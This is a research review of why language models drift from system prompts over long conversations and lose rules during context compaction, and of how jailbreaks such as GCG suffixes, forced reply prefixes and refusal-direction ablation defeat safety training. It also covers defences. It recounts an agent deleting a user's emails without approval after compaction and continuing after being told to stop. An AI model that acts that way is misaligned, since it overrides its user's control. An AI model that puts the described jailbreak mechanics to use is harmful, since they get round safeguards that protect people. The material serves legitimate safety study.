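Stronger settings made the model follow its system prompt better but lowered its accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, so Li and colleagues compared remedies at settings that lowered accuracy equally. Split-softmax matched or beat repeating the system prompt before the user's messages, although repetition worked better in later rounds. Split-softmax also matched or beat a method that exaggerates the difference the system prompt makes to the model's predictions.

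Extra attention to the system prompt evidently helps, but this doesn't prove that lost attention caused the drift, because the boost could be compensating for something else, such as the influence of recent messages. Li and colleagues trace the problem to training, which at the time used plain text or single exchanges rather than long dialogues.

### How often newer models keep a rule

Most 2026 models do much better over a similar number of turns. *When LLMs Forget What They Believe* (Zhu and Yuan, 2026) gave seven models a lasting rule and later checked whether their answers satisfied both the rule and the latest request. The average success rate was 90.9% at turn 3 and 90.0% at turn 12. DeepSeek-V4-Flash succeeded every time. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded 62.4% of the time, and its rate fell 10 points between the first and last tests. Each model had 125 tests, which is too few to make small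 differences between models meaningful.

Models follow instructions less accurately in longer conversations, especially when the instructions change. In *SEQUOR* (2026), accuracy fell by up to 12% over 50 turns in simple set-ups, including one with a single instruction in the first turn. It fell by 27% on average when instructions were added or replaced at random points.

Agents have followed safety rules reliably in tests where the rule stayed in the context and nobody tried to persuade them to break it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company. Each model ran 27 sessions with the rule in its context, and none broke it. In *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an agent was told to suggest emails for deletion but not to act without permission. It deleted nothing in 100 sessions while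 the instruction was in its context, which grew to about 100,000 tokens. One short sentence is a tiny part of an input that long, so dilution alone does not necessarily make a model break a rule.

Models do much worse under persistent pressure. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) followed conversations in which a simulated user kept pressing for harmful help. With one starting prompt, GPT-OSS-20B's rate of safe responses fell from 0.46 at the end of the shorter experiment to 0.28 at a depth of 101. This experiment tests refusals that the model learned in training, not rules in a system prompt. But the simulated user's messages generally became safer while the model's replies became less safe, which shows that the latest message isn't all that matters.

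### Rules that a model can repeat but doesn't apply

A model that breaks a rule from earlier in a conversation can often still state the rule. Zhu and Yuan made two copies of each conversation at the point of the test. They asked the model to answer the next request in one copy and to state the rule in the other. In 88.6% of the cases where the model broke the rule in the first copy, it stated the rule correctly in the second.

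*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) found the same gap in research planning. Seven models received briefs with strict requirements, such as a budget, and revised their proposals over six turns. The models restated the requirements with at least 80% accuracy whenever the restatement was not cut short. Yet when the user kept asking for more novelty or extra components, many of the final proposals no longer met all the requirements. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, this happened in 7.9% of GPT-5.4's runs and 93.4% of Llama-3.3-70B's.

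Most of these failures were less serious than the rates suggest. Opus rated 91% of the failing proposals as only stretching a requirement, though GPT-5.4 judged much more harshly. Human raters found at least one outright violation in 36.6% of the proposals they checked from conversations with pressure, compared with 7.7% of those written in a single turn.

Kruthof also ran conversations in which the user only said "Continue". Pressure lowered adherence by about 0.33 points on a four-point scale compared with these neutral conversations, even after adjusting for the length of the proposals. The content of the user's messages therefore mattered, not just the number of turns.

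A model that can still repeat a rule may not have attended to it while writing its answer, because a head's attention depends on its query. A question about the rule produces queries that match the rule's text, while a request for a better proposal may not. The recall test therefore shows only that the rule remains available when the model is asked to state it. Researchers would also need to measure attention to the rule while the model writes its answer, and check whether restoring that attention makes the model follow the rule.

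### How a prompt fades inside a model

In *A Conditional No-Hair Theorem for Transformers*, Xiang (2026) studied this fading inside the network. The title refers to black holes, which retain very little information about the matter that formed them. Xiang gave a model two different prompts and followed each with the same human-written Wikipedia passage. Any difference between the two runs' vectors at the same token in the passage therefore had to come from the prompts.

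The prompts in a pair differed by one word, were paraphrases of each other, were in different languages or had nothing in common. Xiang used 100 pairs of each type and eight passages per pair, and averaged over the passages to isolate the part of the difference that didn't depend on them. In the Pythia and Qwen2.5 models, its size fell approximately as a power of the distance *t* from the prompt:

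$$\text{difference} \propto t^{-\alpha}$$

Here *α* is the decay exponent, not an attention weight. In trained models, it was roughly 0.55 to 0.7 beyond the first layers. With an exponent of 0.6, a token ten times further from the prompt retains a quarter of the difference. If the difference were proportional to the prompt's share of evenly spread attention, the exponent would be 1 and the token would retain a tenth.

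The exponent was only about 0.2 to 0.5 in untrained models of the same design, so training made the prompt's effect fade faster. Larger differences between prompts did not last proportionally longer. In the last layer of trained Pythia-160m, the exponent was 0.70 for unrelated prompts and 0.69 for prompts that differed by one word.

Xiang also proved that, for a prompt of *P* tokens and a transformer with *L* layers, the difference is at most a constant times

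$$\frac{P\,(L+\ln t)^{L-1}}{t}$$

The proof assumes that attention scores stay bounded and that the vectors entering the normalisation steps don't come too close to zero. Like the dispersion lemma, the theorem describes what must happen eventually. In trained models the constant is so large that the bound isn't useful at the lengths Xiang tested, so the theorem doesn't explain the measured exponents.

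### Direct and relayed information

A later token can get information from the prompt directly, by attending to it, or through a relay, by attending to another token after the prompt that already carries some of that information. Relaying slows the eventual decay and produces the logarithm in the theorem.

Xiang separated the two paths in Pythia-160m. Before training, relaying accounted for 73% to 97% of the remaining difference at late positions in layers after the first, and it faded very slowly, especially in deep layers. Early in training, both paths began to fade faster. By the end of training, their contributions partly cancelled, so Xiang could no longer attribute the overall decay to either path. Attention weights alone were misleading in the final model because sinks dominated them but carried no information specific to the prompt.

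Saved checkpoints show when this faster forgetting began.

| Training step | Decay exponent, layer 11 | Attention to the first token, layer 7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.36 | at most 0.003 |
| 128 | 0.41 | at most 0.003 |
| 256 | 0.52 | at most 0.003 |
| 512 | 0.68 | at most 0.003 |
| 1,000 | 0.66 | at most 0.003 |
| 4,000 | 0.62 | 0.031 |
| 16,000 | 0.62 | 0.071 |
| 143,000 | 0.66 | 0.089 |

Most of the increase in the exponent came between steps 128 and 512, when the first token still received almost no attention, so sinks cannot have started the faster forgetting in this model. They could still affect it later. The result is also weaker evidence about models with strong sinks, because the first token here receives less than a tenth of the attention in layer 7 even at the end of training.

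### Cancelling the dilution

To test whether dilution caused the fading, Xiang raised the scores that later tokens gave to the prompt's tokens, leaving out the first one. If the text has *n* tokens so far and *P* of them belong to the prompt, the method adds

$$s \ln\frac{n}{P}$$

to each of these scores, where *s* sets the strength. At full strength (*s* = 1), this multiplies the exponential of each score by *n/P*. In a head with otherwise equal scores, the prompt's share of attention would then settle near one half as the text grows, instead of falling towards zero.

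Raising any scores by this much might disrupt the model, so Xiang ran a placebo test that applied the same boost to an equally long stretch of text just after the prompt. The table gives the results for the last layer of the trained Pythia-160m.

| Strength *s* | Exponent, boost on prompt | Perplexity | Exponent, placebo | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 | – | 0.65 | – |
| 0.25 | 0.58 | +0.7% | 0.64 | +0.2% |
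| 0.5 | 0.48 | +2.6% | 0.63 | +1.3% |
| 0.75 | 0.36 | +7.1% | 0.59 | +4.2% |
| 1 | 0.25 | +16.1% | 0.53 | +10.3% |

Boosting the prompt slowed the fading much more than the placebo did. The placebo had some effect because the tokens it boosted had already absorbed information from the prompt. When Xiang fitted the strength separately for each head, the fading stopped or slightly reversed, but perplexity rose by at least 140%.

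Xiang concludes that dilution is necessary for the forgetting in these networks. The placebo is good evidence that attention to the prompt controls how much of it remains. But the passages had nothing to do with the prompts, so a model that predicts text well would be expected to forget the prompts. The exponents come from models that weren't trained on dialogue, and a model that was may treat a system prompt differently, because a system prompt should stay relevant throughout a conversation.

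Xiang therefore also tested chat models on an actual instruction, "answer only in French". Over 2,048 generated tokens, a boost of *s* = 0.5 raised the share of outputs entirely in French from 31% to 94% in Qwen2.5-0.5B, and from 84% to between 94% and 100% in Qwen2.5-1.5B. A constant boost with the same average strength did just as well in the larger model.

The same happened in eight-turn conversations in which an English-speaking user kept asking for the next chapter of a story. Without a boost, Qwen2.5-1.5B stayed in French throughout 78% of them. A weak boost raised this to 84%, whether or not it grew with the length of the text. A stronger boost raised it to 91% when it grew and 88% when it stayed constant. If the growing length of the text were the main problem, the growing boost should have done clearly better. However, each figure rests on only 32 conversations, so 88% and 91% differ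 by a single conversation.

As a side effect, boosting also led the model to discuss the instruction itself more often. When Xiang forced Qwen2.5-1.5B to keep writing to a fixed length, the share of outputs that did this in their second half rose from 19% to between 56% and 69%. Much of this was filler after the story had ended.

Xiang worked alone and tested models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Nobody has shown that the exponents or the benefit of a small boost hold for the much larger models that companies deploy.

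### Recent text can preserve a rule or undermine it

A model can keep following an instruction without attending much to the instruction's original words, because its own replies serve as examples. Once it has started writing in French, for instance, the recent French text makes more French likely. When Xiang let models write freely, the prompt's language could still be identified from the generated text after 512 tokens, but changes of detail, wording or genre could not.

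This may explain part of the pattern reported in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), where models break prohibitions more often as a conversation grows but keep following requirements. Gamage tested 12 models but tracked each rule separately in only four, three of which showed the pattern. An agent investigated a software fault and, at turn 2, read a file with eight formatting rules. Between 3 and 23 turns later, Gamage asked it for a long report and checked whether the report followed each rule. The table shows how often two of the three models that showed the pattern followed each rule.

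| Rule | Mistral Large 3, turn 5 | Mistral Large 3, turn 25 | Qwen 3.5, turn 5 | Qwen 3.5, turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Begin with "STATUS:" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% | 100% | 47% | 33% |
| No bullet points | 73% | 20% | 60% | 10% |
| No code blocks | 100% | 53% | 100% | 93% |
| No headers | 100% | 87% | 100% | 100% |
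| No first person | 100% | 97% | 100% | 93% |
| Never use "however" | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The table supports a narrower conclusion than Gamage's warning that bans on revealing passwords could fade in the same way. Most of the decline involved bullet points, compliance with several prohibitions stayed high, and Qwen often broke one of the requirements from the start. Gemma 4 31B, the fourth model, broke almost no rules at any depth. All the rules also concerned arbitrary matters of style, and a model may follow such rules less reliably than a ban on leaking data.

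Gamage attributes the decline to dilution but did not measure attention. A test that added text to the input of two other models suggests that length alone does not explain the decline. About 10,000 tokens of cloud tool descriptions made the models break more rules, but slightly longer neutral descriptions accounted for only 38% of this effect in Gemini 2.5 Flash and none of it in Llama 3.3 70B.

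Another plausible explanation is that the model imitates its earlier replies. Each report that includes the incident number gives the model an example to copy in the next one, while a reply without bullet points gives it no comparable example. Once the model uses a bullet point, later replies can copy that too. Gamage considers this explanation and acknowledges that the experiment cannot separate the effect of imitation on the requirements from the effect of attention. A good test would be to replace the model's earlier replies with ones that follow every rule and see whether the decline disappears.

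*DIAL* (2026) provides more direct evidence that dilution of the instruction isn't the whole explanation. It tried to make a model keep bringing up a chosen concept over ten unrelated requests. An instruction in the first turn had almost no effect by turn 10. The paper's own method steers the model at every token, so it doesn't depend on attention to an old instruction. Its effect lasted longer but was still weaker in the conversation than when the model answered the same requests separately. The accumulated conversation must therefore have weakened the effect in some way other than dilution. According to the paper, training on long contexts reduces the drift.

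### Conflicting instructions and weak training

Besides favoring recent text, models follow the system prompt less often when the user contradicts it. *IHDec* (2026) found this drop even in models that mark the system prompt's tokens to distinguish them from the user's, and it was largest when the user contradicted the system prompt in two turns. The paper attributes this to the conversation history, in which earlier replies reinforce the format that the user asked for. If so, the model may read both instructions and give priority to the user's, rather than overlook the system prompt.

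Differences between models also suggest that training matters. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, models' scores ranged from 62.4% to 100% in conversations with the same structure, and Gemma 4's score barely declined in Gamage's test. A longer input can dilute attention in any softmax model, but some models evidently learn to give a standing instruction a high enough attention score relative to other tokens, or to act on it with little attention. These comparisons can't isolate the effect of training because the models also differ in size and design.

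If models drifted mainly because they lost the original text, repeating it should help a great deal. Leins, Haase and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Prompting Against Persona Drift*. They had GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and two open-weight models play students with ADHD in 1,200 conversations of 28 turns. The symptoms the models portrayed became less consistent with their assigned personas over time. Repeating the full description reduced the rate of this drift by 35% to 38%, while specific advice, such as which behaviour to show more often, reduced it by 87%.

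Both kinds of reminder stayed in the context for only one reply, so the difference isn't due to how long they lasted. The models seem to have benefited from being told what was wrong, as well as from seeing the description again. But the comparison gave the specific advice an advantage, because the program that wrote it had access to the same kind of symptom ratings that Leins and colleagues used to measure success.

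*Rhea* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) attributes the failure to a combination of attention problems, including dilution and the spread of earlier errors. Its system stores lasting instructions separately, places them at the start of every new input, compresses old replies and leaves out irrelevant turns. This raised a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model's scores by 1.04 points on a ten-point scale. The result is useful for building chatbots, but it doesn't show which problem mattered, because the system addresses all of them at once.

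### When the software deletes the rule

A model cannot attend to a rule that is no longer in its input. When a conversation approaches the maximum length, many applications use compaction, which replaces older messages with a summary written by a language model. The summary usually records the task and its progress, but it may leave out a rule about how to do the task.

In February 2026, for example, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, reported that the AI agent OpenClaw had begun deleting her emails without her approval. She had asked it to suggest emails to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. In a post reproduced on Simon Willison's blog, she wrote that her inbox was so large that it had triggered compaction: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction." According to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026), the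 agent deleted hundreds of emails, while the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* mentions only an attempt.

The explanation is Yue's own. It does not account for why the agent carried on after she sent several messages telling it to stop, because an earlier compaction cannot have deleted messages she had not yet sent.

Wang and colleagues recreated the situation with GPT-OSS-120B in the inbox test described above. After compaction, a message told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions. The agent deleted emails in 30 of 100 sessions, and in none before compaction. The instruction was missing from the summary in 28 of those 30 sessions. Restating the instruction reduced the number of sessions with deletions to 13, so the agent sometimes still followed a summary that presented deletion as the task.

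In their wider tests, summaries and other shortening methods kept only 17% of such instructions on average. Keeping only the five most recent turns, for example, almost always removed an instruction from the start. In one set of agent conversations, summaries kept about 90% of instructions when the original had 10,000 tokens, but fewer as the original grew to 100,000. Dilution could contribute, because the summarising model has to find one sentence in a very long text. But the summaries stayed about the same length, so they also had to leave out more of the original.

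Chen tested deletion more directly. Compaction raised the rate of broken rules from 0% to 30% across seven models. In five of these models, counting both ordinary compaction and versions with text designed to disrupt it, agents broke none of the rules that the summary kept and 38% of those it omitted. In a further test, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 60% of sessions after reading a summary without it, and in none after Chen put the rule back. *The Missing Boundary* (2026) reports a similar contrast in four task areas chosen because failures were common there. The rate of loss of control was 0% when summaries kept the limits on the agent's actions and 87% when they omitted them.

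The remedy is to keep rules out of the text that the software summarises. Wang and colleagues extracted lasting instructions and attached them to the summary unchanged, which preserved over 90% of them. Chen found that compaction caused no additional violations when the rule was in a system message that the software left intact. The same rule was vulnerable in a user's message, a memory entry or the output of a tool. Deletion therefore explains the loss of user instructions, like Yue's, better than it explains why models stop following a system prompt that the software protects.

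Evidence from real coding sessions is weaker. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026) examined 269 instructions and excluded those that never became relevant again. Agents violated 7 of the 24 instructions that the summary had dropped (29%) and 26 of the 137 that it had kept (19%), a difference that could easily be due to chance. Most of Claude Opus 4.6's violations happened before the first compaction, while the instructions were still in its context.

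## Do jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the harmful request?

Long conversations and compaction cannot explain the many jailbreaks that succeed in a single short message. In a typical attack, the attacker surrounds the harmful request with other text. One explanation is that this text draws attention away from the request, so the model never detects the harm.

A jailbroken model answers the harmful request, so it can't be ignoring it completely. If jailbreaks work by drawing attention away from the request, the loss would have to affect the heads that lead to a refusal but not those that carry the request's topic into the answer.

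### The fall in attention

Hu, Chen and Ho (2025), in *Attention Slipping*, measured attention in four open-weight chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using 100 harmful requests. For each head, they added up the weights that the last token of the input gave to the tokens of the request. They then compared this total with the total for the same request on its own:

$$\text{attention rate} = \frac{\text{attention to the request with the attacker's text}}{\text{attention to the request alone}}$$

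They began with GCG, an automated attack that appends a suffix of apparently meaningless tokens to the request. The median attention rate across the heads of Gemma2-9B fell from about 0.8 at the start of the attack to about 0.3 by the end. The suffix had 60 tokens throughout, so the added length may explain the initial loss of attention but not the later drop.

Hu and colleagues found the same pattern in two other families of jailbreak. One places the request inside a longer scenario, and the other puts it after invented dialogues in which an assistant complies with harmful requests. They took finished jailbreaks of each kind and replaced varying amounts of the attacker's text, from none to all, with the letter "x". The more of the text they kept, the more often the attack succeeded and the less attention the request received.

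These results are correlations. The attacker's text could lower attention to the request and also make the model comply in some other way, and replacing the text removes both effects. The tests of two existing defences, Token Highlighter and SmoothLLM, have the same problem. Stronger versions raised the attention rate and stopped more attacks, but both defences alter the prompt's text or the vectors that represent it.

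The attention rate also doesn't show where the lost attention went. If a sink's weight rose from 0.90 to 0.97, the request's weight would fall to 30% of its earlier value. That would produce the same attention rate of 0.3, even though the attacker's text had gained no attention.

### Attention sharpening

Hu and colleagues also proposed a defence that changes attention directly. Attention sharpening divides the scores of the prompt's tokens by a temperature *T* below 1, then rescales the weights so that the prompt as a whole keeps the same total attention:

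$$\alpha'_i = \left(\sum_{j=1}^{n}\alpha_j\right)\frac{e^{s_i/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n} e^{s_j/T}}$$

Here *n* is the number of tokens in the prompt. They tested the defence on jailbreaks that had all succeeded against the unprotected models. For harmless requests, they also measured how often a judge preferred the model's answers over those of an older OpenAI model. The table gives averages over the four models.

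| Defence | Attack success rate | Win rate on harmless requests |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 83.2% |
| Attention sharpening | 51% | 80.7% |
| Token Highlighter | 48% | 82.9% |
| SmoothLLM | 29% | 66.1% |

The average combines very different results for different models. With sharpening, 28% of the attacks still worked on Gemma2-9B and 75% on Mistral-7B. The test also included only attacks that had already succeeded, which makes any defence look better than it is, because a jailbreak that only just works on one version of a model may fail after almost any change to it.

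A better test is an adaptive attack, which the attacker develops against the specific defence. When Hu and colleagues ran GCG against the sharpened models, its average success rate fell from 42% without the defence to 34% at a temperature of 0.4 and 23% at 0.2. Most of the benefit came from models that were easy to attack. In Qwen2.5-7B, the rate fell from 63% to 11% at the lower temperature, while in Llama-3.1-8B it fell only from 11% to 9%. The lower temperature also made answers to harmless requests worse.

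Like the scaling methods for long inputs, sharpening favours whichever token already has the highest score, which may not be in the request. Suppose a token in the attacker's text has 70% of the prompt's attention and a token in the request has 30%. At a temperature of 0.4, the request's share falls to 11%. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that attention may concentrate on the attacker's text, but argue that the attack would still fail because the model would ignore the harmful request instead of answering it.

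Sharpening could also make a head with a strong sink more dormant. In the earlier example, where the sink has a score of 6 and token A has a score of 2, a temperature of 0.4 would reduce A's weight from 0.018 to 0.00005. This applies if the method rescales the first token along with the rest of the prompt, as the formula implies. A lower attack success rate could therefore result from more attention to the request, less attention to it, or a general disturbance of the model, so the defence's success is weak evidence that lost attention causes jailbreaks.

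### Blocking the attacker's suffix

Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025), in *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, provide much better causal evidence. They studied GCG suffixes, mainly in Gemma2-2B, and used knockouts to find where a suffix has its effect.

In 1,000 successful jailbreaks, the researchers blocked one later part of the sequence at a time from attending to the suffix, in every layer. The jailbreak almost always failed when they blocked the end of the chat template, the few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's reply. It failed only occasionally when they blocked the words of the reply. Most of the suffix's influence therefore passes through the template tokens before the model writes anything.

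The knockout might have worked only because it stopped the model from beginning its reply with a word like "Sure". To test this, Ben-Tov and colleagues forced the reply to begin with a phrase of agreement and repeated the experiment. For most suffixes, the knockout still made more than 60% of the jailbreaks fail.

They also tested whether activity at the template tokens was enough to produce a jailbreak. They paired 300 failed attempts with successful ones for the same request, then copied the attention outputs at the template tokens from the successful run into the failed one. Although the failed prompt's text was unchanged, the model now complied in most cases. Also copying the outputs at the first few tokens of the reply increased compliance only slightly.

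These experiments show that attention to the suffix causes the jailbreak, but not whether it does so by reducing attention to the request. Knocking out attention to the suffix also raises the attention weights on the request, and a patched attention output contains both more from the suffix and less from the request. The suffix might therefore work by displacing the request or by adding information that favours compliance.

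### How much the suffix displaces

To see how much each part of the prompt contributes, Ben-Tov and colleagues calculated a dominance score at the last template token:

$$D_{\mathcal T} = \frac{\left\langle \sum_{i \in \mathcal T}\sum_h y_{i,h},\; y \right\rangle}{\lVert y \rVert^2}$$

Here *y* is the full attention output of a layer, and *y<sub>i,h</sub>* is what token *i* adds to it through head *h*. The score is the share of the output contributed by a group of tokens 𝒯, and the shares of all tokens add up to 1. The score equals the signed share from the first section, summed over tokens and heads.

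In one example, the request's contribution faded after layer 7 and the suffix dominated from layer 15 onwards, supplying nearly the whole output in some layers. Across 30 harmful requests, GCG suffixes had more than 1.5 times the dominance of other suffixes of similar length, which included random words, formatting instructions and handwritten jailbreaks that order the model to comply. Such extreme displacement may therefore be specific to automatically generated suffixes, and handwritten jailbreaks probably depend more on their meaning.

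Some GCG suffixes work on many requests besides the one used to create them. Ben-Tov and colleagues generated 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B and tested them on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on more than 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%. In a sample of 350 suffixes, the share of requests a suffix worked on had a rank correlation of 0.55 with its average dominance in layer 20. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the correlation was 0.62 at the best layer.

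The correlation remained when the researchers used only attempts that ended in refusal. Suffixes that work widely therefore tend to have high dominance even when they fail, so dominance is not just a by-product of the model complying. But a correlation of 0.55 leaves about 70% of the variation in the suffixes' ranks unexplained.

### Suppressing the strongest weights

Ben-Tov and colleagues used this finding to build a defence. They selected the largest 1% of the attention weights from the template tokens to the user's message and divided each by ten. The method can be applied without identifying which words belong to an attacker. It excludes special tokens, so a BOS sink keeps its full weight.

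For each model, they assembled 1,500 GCG jailbreaks, chosen so that 60% succeeded without the defence.

| Model | Attack success before | After | Win rate on harmless requests | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 60% | 9% | 65.6% → 63.4% | 56.7% → 55.7% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60% | 16% | 35.2% → 34.2% | 57.5% → 56.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60% | 24% | 54.3% → 52.7% | 67.3% → 66.7% |

The defence stopped most of these attacks and did little harm to the models' other abilities. However, the attacks were fixed in advance, and an attacker who knew about the defence might find suffixes that spread their influence over more weights.

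The test also helps show whether the suffix works by drawing attention away from the request or by adding content of its own. It reduces the largest attention weights after softmax, so the other weights don't rise to make up the total. The request gets no extra attention in that step, and may lose some if its own weights are among those reduced. The attacks still failed, which suggests that they owe much of their effect to what the suffix adds. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the request still makes up a larger share of the reduced output, and later layers may respond to that.

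### Refusal as a direction

Other researchers explain jailbreaks by their effect on the model's internal signal to refuse. In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. They averaged the residual-stream vectors that followed harmful requests and did the same for harmless requests. The difference between the two averages is the refusal direction.

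Removing the component along this direction throughout the network largely stopped the models from refusing harmful requests. Adding the direction made them refuse harmless ones too. For example, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that this could be dangerous.

This is compatible with the attention account. The direction is the form the refusal signal takes inside the model, while attention may determine whether information about harm reaches the positions where that signal forms. Arditi and colleagues connected the two in Qwen 1.8B, using one adversarial suffix and 128 harmful requests. The suffix lowered the activation along the refusal direction at the last token to about the level of a harmless request. A random suffix of the same length left it high, so dilution by a few extra tokens cannot explain the drop.

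Arditi and colleagues then examined the eight heads that contributed most to the refusal direction. These heads normally attended to the request, but their attention shifted to the adversarial suffix when it was present. At least in this case, attention moved to the attacker's text and not just to a sink. They note that the result comes from a single model and a single suffix. They also measured the shift without reversing it, so the evidence is only correlational.

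Srivastava and Panda (2026), in *Attention Is Where You Attack*, report that diverting the attention of certain heads can stop a model from refusing, although removing those heads does not. They identified these "safety heads" by measuring how much attention each head gave to the system prompt while the model wrote its reply. But the system prompt comes at the start of the input, so if the measurement included the BOS token, it would have picked out heads with strong sinks.

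Srivastava and Panda don't mention the BOS token or sinks, but they probably left the token out of their scores. Their highest score in Llama-3-8B was 0.59. Nearly half the heads in the closely related Llama 3.1 8B give the first token an average weight of at least 0.8, so including BOS should have produced many higher scores. The heads were therefore probably attending to the system prompt itself, although some of its tokens could act as weaker sinks.

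Their finding about removal does not hold for every head involved in refusal. *When Thinking Backfires* (2025) identified heads that attend strongly to an empty reasoning section when the model processes a harmful request. Removing these heads reduced refusal more than removing random ones. The two studies selected heads differently, so the results don't contradict each other.

### Harm that the model still registers

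Yin, Han and Li (2026), in *Robust Harmful Features Under Jailbreak Attacks*, found that many of a model's internal signs that a request is harmful remain when the request is jailbroken. If jailbreaks worked by hiding the request from the model, these signs should disappear. From about 10,000 attacks, the researchers kept those in which the model refused the plain request but answered the jailbroken version, which left 378 pairs of requests for Llama-2-7B-Chat and 176 for Llama-3-8B-Instruct.

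The researchers measured how much each head added to the refusal direction at the end of the prompt. The jailbreaks weakened this contribution in about 20 heads per model, mostly in the first four layers, and strengthened it in a similar number, mainly in the middle layers. So some heads added more to the refusal direction even when a jailbreak succeeded.

When Yin and colleagues lowered the refusal signal in eight of the weakened heads, without any jailbreak in the prompt, Llama-3 complied with 95% of harmful requests and Llama-2 with 82%. When they did the same to about 20 random heads, the models complied with only 4% and 10%. Weakening a few specific heads is therefore enough to defeat refusal, although real jailbreaks may also work in other ways.

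To find out why those heads weakened, Yin and colleagues split each head's signal into contributions from the request and from the attacker's text, on a scale where zero is the average for harmless prompts. The request's tokens contributed similar amounts in the weakened and strengthened heads. The attacker's text had a median contribution of about −1.5 in the weakened heads and +1.5 in the strengthened ones.

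The attacker's text made a negative contribution, which suggests that it pushed the weakened heads away from refusal. If it had only taken up attention, its contribution should have been close to zero. This agrees with the suppression test, in which attacks failed even though the request gained no attention. The calculation doesn't rule out that the request also lost attention, because it multiplies each token's signal by its attention weight.

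Under attack, the surviving signal's average size across heads in the middle layers fell to 56% of its usual level in Llama-2 and 72% in Llama-3. Removing the strengthened heads reduced it by only another 18% and 14%, respectively, so most of it must come from elsewhere.

Still, enough of these internal signals remained for Yin and colleagues to build a detector that reads them without further training. On SALAD-Bench, a test of adversarial prompts, the detector scored 0.98 out of 1 with Gemma-2B. Judging the same prompts by whether the model refused them scored 0.27. The model therefore held information about the harm that its answers did not reflect.

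*HARC* (2026) offers a possible explanation for this gap. It finds separate directions for harmfulness and refusal, which diverge most in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Some jailbreaks may therefore suppress refusal whether or not the model represents the request as harmful. But in *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), rewording harmful requests to look innocent also affected the features for harm in a Gemma model and, to a lesser extent, a Llama model.

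The signal can even return after the model has begun to comply. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) takes the template tokens that normally introduce the assistant's turn and inserts them in the middle of a harmful reply. The vectors at these tokens distinguish harmful from harmless text much more clearly than those at the last word of the reply, and increasingly so as the harmful reply gets longer. Information about harm is therefore still available to later tokens, but the model does not normally act on it.

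### Safety training that shapes the first words

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) attributes this failure to how developers train models to refuse. The researchers compared how chat models and their base models predicted each token of the same harmful answers. The predictions differed greatly for the first few tokens and much less afterwards, so safety training had mainly changed how a reply begins.

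Starting a reply with a refusal can make even a model without safety training look safe. The base version of Llama-2-7B gave harmful answers to 69% of 330 harmful requests. When Qi and colleagues forced its replies to start with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2% and 16%, depending on the phrase. For the base version of Gemma-7B, it fell from 85% to between 1% and 14%.

When Qi and colleagues forced chat models to begin their replies with the opening tokens of a harmful answer, the attack success rate rose quickly from near zero to over 50% as they added more tokens. Training gives a model little practice at recovering from such a start, because people rarely write example replies that begin to comply and then refuse, and a model that has learned to refuse at once rarely produces them itself. Qi and colleagues found that adding such examples to the training data often made models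 more robust.

*ShallowDefend* (2026) describes safety training in current models as still acting almost entirely on the first few tokens. Its proposed method also intervenes early, but trains the model to write an assessment and a decision before it replies.

Shallow safety training fits well with the knockout results. If refusal depends on the first few words, an attacker only has to influence the positions from which the model predicts them, and the critical path that Ben-Tov and colleagues found ends at those positions. But shallow training can't fully explain GCG, because blocking the suffix still made most of the jailbreaks fail when the reply had already begun with a phrase of agreement. The suffix must therefore do more than change the opening.

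Shallow training also explains jailbreaks that don't depend on drawing attention away from the harmful request. For example, an attacker can force the first words of the model's reply. This adds only a few tokens, and they concern the request itself, so they are unlikely to work by distracting the model from it.

Another explanation, which Wei and colleagues proposed in 2023, is that training gives models competing goals. A model learns both to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak can set the first goal against the second. This is compatible with the attention account, since a head that attends to the attacker's instructions may cause the model to comply instead of refusing. But a model can also read both the request and the instruction to comply, and give priority to the instruction. The handwritten jailbreaks in Ben-Tov and colleagues' comparison, which followed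 an example from Wei and colleagues, had much lower dominance than GCG suffixes, so they may work this way.

All these explanations allow attention to play a role, so finding that attention to the request fell does not rule any of them out. The evidence for an attention mechanism is strongest for GCG suffixes, where blocking or weakening attention to the suffix stops the attack. For other jailbreaks, the evidence is mostly correlational.

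### Jailbreaks that keep working

Once a model has answered one harmful request, it may also answer the next. Yang, Xiao and colleagues tested this in *Many-Turn Jailbreaking* (2025) on 15 models that are now old, including the Llama 2 family and Claude 3 Sonnet. They attacked each model in the first turn with one of four methods, then asked further harmful questions without a new attack.

When the first attack had succeeded and the next question followed up on the same topic, the average success rate was 53% to 65%, depending on the method. Yang and colleagues also asked questions on unrelated topics, whether or not the first attack had worked, and the average success rate for these was 20% to 29%. The rates varied widely between models. After a GCG attack, Llama 2 7B answered about 4% of the unrelated questions and Zephyr answered 66%.

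These figures probably overstate persistence, especially for unrelated questions. A weakly protected model such as Zephyr might have answered many of those questions without any earlier attack. In 9% to 11% of cases on average, the second question got an answer even though the first attack had failed, so earlier compliance cannot explain those answers.

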